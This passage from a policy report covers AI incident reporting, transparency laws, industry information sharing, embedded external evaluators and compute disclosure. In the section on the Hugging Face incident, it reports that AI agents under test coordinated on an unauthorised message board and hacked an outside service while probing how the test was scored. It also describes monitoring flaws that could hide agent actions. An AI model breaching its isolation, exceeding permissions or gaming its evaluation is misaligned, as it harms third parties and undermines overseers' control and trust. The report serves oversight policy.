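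To register in New York and Illinois, a privately held developer will have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. This information is hard for outsiders to find, and it would let officials see whether a foreign state had bought a stake. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that New York has opened its registration portal and that companies must use it by 1 January 2027.

### What counts as an incident

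Security analysts would probably most want to hear about thefts of model weights. Under the three state laws, a theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and secretly ran them on its own computers, the developer would probably not have to report it. Loss of control is also reportable only if it injures or kills someone.

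Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

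Other US laws fill little of the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must, however, disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. This rule might require a listed developer to disclose a theft of model weights that the state AI laws do not cover.

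California's 15-day reporting deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois are further apart than they look because they run from different moments. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment in a way that meets one of the definitions. Staff have good reason to believe this has happened on day 2 and confirm it on day 20. New York and Illinois would require a report by day 5. If "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it, the report there would be due on day 35. California could close most of this gap by counting its 15 days from reasonable belief.

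California, Illinois and New York can all pass incident reports to the federal government, but only New York's law expressly lets officials pass on the summaries about internal use as well. California and Illinois restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know and leave them off the list of reports that officials may share with the federal government. A federal analyst who wants to know about internal use may therefore have to ask an office inside New York's financial regulator.

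Analysts outside government will see only yearly reports, which start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The incident data in them will be anonymous and aggregated.

### Whether anyone checks

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for giving the public a "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar criticism and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report their concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. New York's law has no such protection, according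 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois goes furthest, requiring a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

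The audit will give a security analyst limited information, because the auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including following its own framework, but doesn't have to measure what the model can do. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, so a developer could withhold a trade secret even from the officials who enforce the law. Illinois's requirement that summaries of risk assessments be machine-readable may be more useful, because it will make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one stops reporting something.

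The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous AI behaviour. It argues that the law's reports will give lawmakers the evidence they need to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. It adds that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

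Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but the law has to collect the right evidence. A California official who reads every report for five years might learn a lot about safety practices but almost nothing about how fast developers are automating research. New York has the easiest remedy because its office can consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could ask for the start date of internal use without waiting for the legislature.

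### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to supplying the information about compute that analysts need. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies must also keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and time, and known or estimated energy use. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the content used for training.

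The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each of its most capable models, a report containing the risk analysis and test results. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

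The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with New York's single 72-hour limit. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule expressly covers the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. An American developer could therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office in Brussels without having to report it to any American state.

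It is less clear whether a defence ministry would then hear of it, because the Act leaves national security to the member states and binds officials who receive company information to confidentiality. Much of the most useful material also reaches the AI Office only on request, so its staff have to know what to ask for.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they publish. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

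The fall in the average score probably overstates the loss of openness, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The average is less informative than the areas where companies disclosed least, which were their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. A company could also raise its score considerably without telling a security analyst anything useful, because an indicator about copyright counts as much as one about compute.

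### Confidential reports and government testing

The US government once planned to collect more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. It also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter, including companies' plans for the next six months.

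President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The rule would have given officials regular figures on training plans and large clusters, which no state law provides. It would not have shown how developers divide their chips between research and serving customers, or how quickly algorithms were improving.

CAISI mainly has access to models. In August 2024, its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. Access lets government testers choose their own computing budgets and tasks, including tasks that the developer isn't cleared to see. But access alone doesn't show whether the company has a stronger model or how many chips it could devote to running the one being tested. CAISI would have to ask for those facts separately. It can test open-weight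 models without anyone's permission, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several from DeepSeek.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, so a developer that disliked its test results could decline to submit its next model. Still, UK AISI has given outside analysts some of the best public evidence on hacking. Its results on Zero Energy included success rates, costs, and how the test differed from a real attack, which is more detail than any state law requires.

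The newest federal arrangement is a framework for voluntary review before release, which follows a June 2026 executive order. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House shared draft standards with the leading developers in July but had not made a draft public by the end of the month. They add that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

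Without a review before release, officials wouldn't know that a developer had finished a model the public couldn't yet use. After a handful of reviews, they could work out the usual delay between completion and release. Outside analysts could do the same only if the government published the dates.

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies, deals mainly with how the companies supervise themselves. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reports that administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 and agreed these dates:

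- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce internal controls
- by 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance

None of these milestones commits a company to giving the government any figures. The auditor will work for the company, and the committee will be part of its board. Analysts may still benefit indirectly, because a company that has to monitor its models' access to outside systems will keep records that a later law could require it to share.

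At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Announcing a conclusion without revealing the evidence is one way for the government to use confidential information for the public's benefit. An allied government that uses the same cryptography will probably still want to see the evidence.

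### The facts that nobody has to report

The next table compares existing arrangements with the facts that analysts most need. It leaves out what companies volunteer.

| Fact | Where it comes from | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request |
| Planned capacity, split of compute, throughput and algorithmic efficiency | No regular reporting duty | Nobody |
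| Start of internal use | No duty to give the date; testing before release gives a rough idea | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Automation of AI research | Summaries of internal-use risk, if the developer's assessment covers it | State offices |
| Hacking and biology results | Public summaries; fuller results from EU model reports and government tests | The public; the AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | EU Code of Practice, within five days | AI Office |
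| Owners of a private developer | Registration | New York and Illinois |

The second row contains most of the highest-ranked facts about computing power. These facts describe what a company or country can do with all its chips, while lawmakers have concentrated on what a single model might do in a single disaster.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would move much of the state system to the federal government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a larger draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to an Under Secretary of Commerce, and large developers would also report catastrophic risks. Large developers would register publicly and undergo a yearly audit.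 *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, down from 15 days in the earlier draft.

*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is most useful to security analysts for its definition of an incident, which includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control even if nobody is injured. One federal department would therefore learn of every known theft from a frontier developer within three days. That department also contains CAISI and runs export controls on chips, so it could compare the reports with what it already knows. The reports would cover only incidents and risks, so they would leave out most of the facts about compute.

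The bill could also end New York's power to ask developers for more information. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that California and New York already let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, while Illinois also requires equivalent audits and risk assessments.

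If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

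Two other bills face the same deadline. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require certain developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. A voluntary system would miss the cases that matter most, because companies have the strongest reason to keep quiet about their most alarming incidents.

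In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards. Like the state laws, it would reveal little about how companies use their computing power.

Governments receive incident reports after something has already gone wrong. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed an early-warning scheme that would start when someone finds a dangerous capability. The developer or outside tester who found it would tell a central coordinator in government, who would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. This suits security analysts better than incident reporting because it could give them weeks or months of warning before an adversary has the same capability.

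Part of such a scheme now exists for software. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. Gold Eagle would be well suited to reports of a flaw in a water-pump controller, but not to reports that a model could design a much better submarine detector, although a navy would want to know about that capability at least as soon as the flaw.

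### Whether agencies can use what they receive

CNAS warned in November 2025 that agencies may lack the staff to use the information they receive. The main difficulty is hiring people who can judge whether a developer's summary is right. That takes people who have built or tested frontier models, and developers can pay them far more than a state government can. Reading the summaries would take less staff. If six large developers each sent a quarterly summary to three states, the states would receive 72 a year, and one person could read them all.

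As a small example, by the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. An emergency office also has no particular expertise in foreign armed forces, so its staff may recognise that a model is dangerous without knowing how a rival state would view it.

The FRONTIER Act could overload the federal office that would implement it. According to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the office would review every incident and risk report, license the organisations that verify developers' compliance, define when a change to a model is substantial, and revise the thresholds that determine which developers the Act covers. It would also advise on emergency orders to restrict a developer's training or deployment.

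Analysts should want a broader definition of an incident, but it would add to the office's workload. In the earlier example, agents at one company exceeded their permissions 40 times a day. If each case counted as a loss of control, that company would send about 14,600 reports a year. The office could ask for immediate reports only when an agent reached an outside system or obtained model weights, and for monthly totals of all other cases. The totals would still show whether such cases were becoming more common.

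Some of this work has funding. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. The Paypers reports that New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' safety frameworks. If the centre ran its own tests, state officials would no longer have to take a developer's summary on trust.

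Developers have only a weak argument against giving a government office a few well-defined numbers, though they could fairly object to handing over everything if the office can't interpret sensitive information or keep it safe. An official needs no training in machine learning to see that internal use now starts five months before release instead of two weeks. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said at the same conference where Obernolte spoke that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and third-party audits.

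### Slow notification

In August 2026, OpenAI learned of an incident involving access to an Australian government portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

A delay like this can be dangerous even if the agent's intrusion does no damage, because a government that mistakes it for a foreign attack may begin to retaliate before hearing from the company.

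The three American state laws would probably not have helped. New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. If a model accessed a portal and nobody was injured, the incident would have to be reported only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer would report to a state office in the United States, and none of the laws requires it to warn a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered.

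A developer may reasonably need time to find out what happened, and the state laws allow for this by requiring only a short, plain statement at first and letting the developer amend it later. A false alarm sent to a foreign government could cause a crisis of its own, which is a reason to word the first message carefully and send it through a channel that both governments trust. A better rule would give the developer 24 hours to tell the owner of the affected system that an AI agent may have entered it, and 72 hours to give its own government a first account. The warning to the owner needs only the time, the address of the system and a contact at the company, none of which a competitor could use.

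## Sharing through industry bodies and independent examiners

Six developers already have a private channel for warning each other about dangerous flaws, and two of them have begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies with access to internal records. These arrangements weren't designed for security analysts, but they convey information that developers won't publish, and they don't require Congress to act.

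### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a member may share only what belongs to one of three categories:

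- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or tampered training data
- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model acting on its own

The agreement also limits members to nine uses of what they receive. Five are defensive: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, preparing for incidents, strengthening safeguards, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. The other four are safety-related training, safety evaluations, safety research, and internal safety policy. For example, if one member finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen, it can send the prompt to the other five members. They may use the prompt to test their own models and train them to refuse, but not to build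 a better biology model for sale.

The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It gives few details, and its brief mentions no penalty for a member that breaks the rules. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear.

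The results are also hard to judge. In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them improve their security. It doesn't say how many items they shared or name a flaw that anyone fixed as a result.

The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' businesses as well as the public. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors training on their models' outputs (distillation). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Security analysts would like to see the same data because it would help them judge how much of a rival's progress depends on distillation,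 but under the agreement the companies share it with each other and not with analysts.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which leaves out most of the facts analysts need, such as a company's chip count, how it divides its computing power and when it began using a model internally. A test of whether a model can do AI research might count as evidence about autonomy, but judging the balance of power between states is not among the nine uses. According to a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and hoped to bring in other frontier companies. In late June, the brief was still the latest update listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

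### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and aims to prevent harm. Incident reporting goes from a company to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage during the incident. For example, if an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, the developer might share what it learned. If the agent gets out, cutting off its access is part of the response, and the developer has to report the event if it meets a legal definition.

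The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report. In New York, for example, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has reason to believe one has occurred. A message telling competitors about an escaped agent would be good evidence that the developer had reason to believe this, so a cautious lawyer might advise against sending it.

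The warning is partly self-interested, because a company could discuss serious incidents in a protected channel instead of reporting them. The law can prevent this by barring regulators from using the message as evidence while still requiring the developer to report any incident that meets the definition.

### How aviation does it

American aviation has used a similar rule for fifty years. In December 1974, an airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

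The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but reports go to the space agency NASA, which can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They then send back the part of the form that identifies the reporter, and remove names, companies and exact dates before a report enters the public database. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it, but doesn't reveal who reported it.

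The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Someone who broke a rule by mistake and files within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension, if the FAA has not found that they broke a rule in the previous five years. The FAA still records the violation, and airlines still have to report accidents to the authorities.

The system has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation evidently trust it. But the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common the hazard is, because people choose what to report.

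Removing names works less well for AI. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies could lose control of a thousand agents at once, so readers would quickly guess which company had. AI engineers who report problems also risk losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. They have no licence for a regulator to revoke, so they would need protection from their employers more than from a regulator. A reporting scheme for AI would probably work best for small failures that are common across companies, such as an agent trying a password it was not supposed to use. Engineers' reports would not replace a company's official figures on computing power.

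### How companies kept earlier promises

Critics of voluntary sharing can cite the record of the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

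The companies did much better at joining a forum than at showing that they had told anyone anything:

| Commitment | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Join a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Use one that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All sixteen companies satisfied the first indicator by belonging to a US government consortium, whether or not they shared any information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the last indicator through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.

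These scores measure what companies can prove in public, which may be less than they do, especially to protect model weights. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, so some results depend on judgement. The evidence also predates the Forum's agreement.

Forum members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum makes companies keep their promises, because membership itself earned some companies a point and the commitments suit large model developers better than companies such as Salesforce. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a public progress report after, say, six months. The Forum could do something similar with little effort by publishing how many items its members share in each category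 every year and how many led to a fix.

### The Hugging Face incident

An outside examiner can check a company's claims against internal records that the company won't publish. The clearest case so far began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The attack lasted until 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

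On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, alongside reports by METR and by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

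OpenAI could have counted the messages itself, but its account of the agents' motives would have been less convincing, because the company has an interest in how dangerous its agents appear. The motives also matter to security analysts, because they suggest that what looks like a coordinated foreign attack could be a badly contained test.

A separate exercise produced stronger evidence that outsiders find problems a company has missed. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of the monitoring system, and another might have let coding agents act with their users' full permissions. Such flaws affect how far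 anyone can trust the company's own count of incidents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing and would gain from more demand for it, but its point about timing is right.

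Examiners also need access that doesn't depend on an incident becoming public. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest this allegation in court, but if it is even roughly right, an examiner OpenAI invited to study only the most famous incident would have missed nearly all of them.

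### Examiners inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that by early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

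The terms have improved since the summer pilot:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
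| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's risk assessments | Two reports |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| What the examiner can say about removals | Nothing specific | It can dispute them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

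METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR has the highest. The nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

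Another limit on Apollo's work at OpenAI is that it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI chooses which resources to provide to suit each assessment, while METR has close to employee-level access at Anthropic.

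An examiner can make redactions less harmful by reading the removed passages and telling the public whether they matter. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the reasons for each kind of redaction. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such review works well for passages that add detail to an argument, but less well when the removed passages are the main evidence, as in METR's October assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, because readers then have to trust METR's judgement.

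Examiners are less independent if the developer they examine pays them or chooses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it examines or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), though it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Company accountants also take fees from the firms they audit, but they follow standards that someone else wrote, and AI evaluators have no agreed standards yet. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a fee from any one developer, but it still needs each developer's permission to carry out an examination. A fund that every developer paid into, with someone else choosing the examiners, would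 solve both problems.

The companies also worry that examiners will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That may be sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would be a mistake. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is one of the few bodies that could measure the same thing in the same way at two frontier developers.

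At OpenAI, Apollo is looking for models that work against their developer's intentions, and METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. So far, none of these examiners has a mandate to report how many chips run internal agents or how long OpenAI uses a model before releasing it.

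In its October post, Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and says that evaluators will see sensitive information and publish their reasoned conclusions. An examiner could therefore report that the computing power used by internal agents had at least doubled since June, without giving the June or current figure. Analysts would learn that their warning time might be shrinking, without the report giving competitors much they could copy.

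### Pooling figures from several companies

A neutral body could collect the same figures from every developer and publish only the totals. Each quarter, companies would fill in one form, with common definitions, stating how many chips they have, how many serve customers and how many run internal agents. The body would query anything odd, then publish the totals after a fixed delay.

Analysts can answer some questions with only a total across companies. For example, an estimate of National Inference Compute doesn't depend on which American company has the chips. A total of the chips serving customers would also show roughly how much capacity a government could redirect in a crisis.

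With five or six contributors, the weakness is still that each can subtract its own figure from the total. How much it learns about the others depends on how unequal the figures are. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If those estimates were exactly right, OpenAI could subtract its own 1.7 million and learn that the other four had 4.4 million between them, but not Google DeepMind's share.

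The result is very different when one company is far ahead. Suppose the leading company runs internal agents on 60,000 chips, the second on 30,000 and four others on 1,000 each, for a total of 94,000. The second company can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that the leader uses at most 64,000, which is within 7% of the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely, for instance to within 10%. That rule would block the total for internal agents but not the total for all chips. Unfortunately, it would also block a total for a new capability that only one company has, which is what analysts most need to hear about.

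Contributors often know something about each other's figures. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so it could subtract part of Anthropic's figure from the total as well as its own. Outsiders can use satellite images to see which data centres have opened. If the total rises by 400,000 chips in a quarter when only one large data centre opened, they can guess who added them.

Adding random noise to the total doesn't help with so few companies, because the noise has to be large enough to hide any one company's whole contribution. Under differential privacy, the standard method, hiding a contribution of up to 2 million chips at a common privacy setting would throw the published total off by more than 1.4 million half the time, so Epoch AI's public estimates would probably be more accurate.

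Companies can use cryptography to compute the total themselves, so that no neutral body can leak their figures. Each company splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the true number, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other companies. Every company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. These results add up to the total, and nobody has seen another company's figure. But a company can still subtract its own figure from the total to learn the combined figure for the others, and the method can't detect a false number. An embedded examiner could check for one by comparing the company's figure with its cloud bills before the figure is entered.

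For figures that fail the statistical test, the body could report that a company has crossed a threshold instead of publishing a total. It might announce only that at least one company now gives more than half of its research computing power to internal agents. Each competitor could rule itself out but would still have several candidates. This would also be more useful to analysts than a total, since their warning time depends on the leading company, not the average.

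The Frontier Model Forum could run the pool because it already has secure channels, but its members are the companies that would supply the figures. Another candidate is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA plans to create rules for reporting incidents and a system for accrediting auditors, according to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, so it could also write the common definitions that a pool needs. But its founders don't expect to include Meta at first, so SAFA's totals would leave out one of the five largest users of AI chips.

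NASA could win pilots' trust because it had no power to punish them. The US Census Bureau is probably the nearest equivalent for company figures. Federal law lets it use companies' answers only for statistics and forbids it to show them to regulators or prosecutors. An employee who reveals them can go to prison for up to five years. The bureau also has long experience deciding which totals are safe to publish. The same law would stop the bureau from warning defence officials about a sudden change at one company, so the government would still need a separate confidential report to learn of such changes.

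## Sharing with rival states and checking what is declared

Information that reassures a developer's own government makes a rivalry more stable only if the rival government also learns and believes it. In the earlier example, a trailing state strikes if it thinks the probability of an abrupt lead is above 0.2. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.3 and the leading state announces that no abrupt lead is coming. A leading state about to gain one would announce the same thing, so the trailing state's estimate stays at 0.3.

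A check can change this even if it misses many false announcements. Suppose the trailing state has a test that would expose half of all false announcements and never casts doubt on a true one. If the announcement passes, the state's belief that it is false falls to about 0.18, and the state waits. The leader therefore has to let its rival check something, but it doesn't have to prove its claim beyond doubt.

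### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

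In their model, an agreement works only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. Monitoring also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

The requirements can conflict, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a state would gain 30 units by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It has no expected gain from cheating once the chance of being caught reaches 60%. Suppose also that any inspection thorough enough to catch more than 75% of cheating would show the rival how to attack successfully. Both sides can then accept a detection rate between 60% and 75%. But if undetected cheating would gain the state 80 units, the chance of being caught must be at least 80%, and any inspection that thorough would also show the rival how to attack.

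The conflict is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse where a state keeps other secrets at the same site.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could spot a battleship years before it was finished. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories that made commercial planes could switch to bombers. Inspections could have verified a limit, but Britain opposed them because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to protect it.

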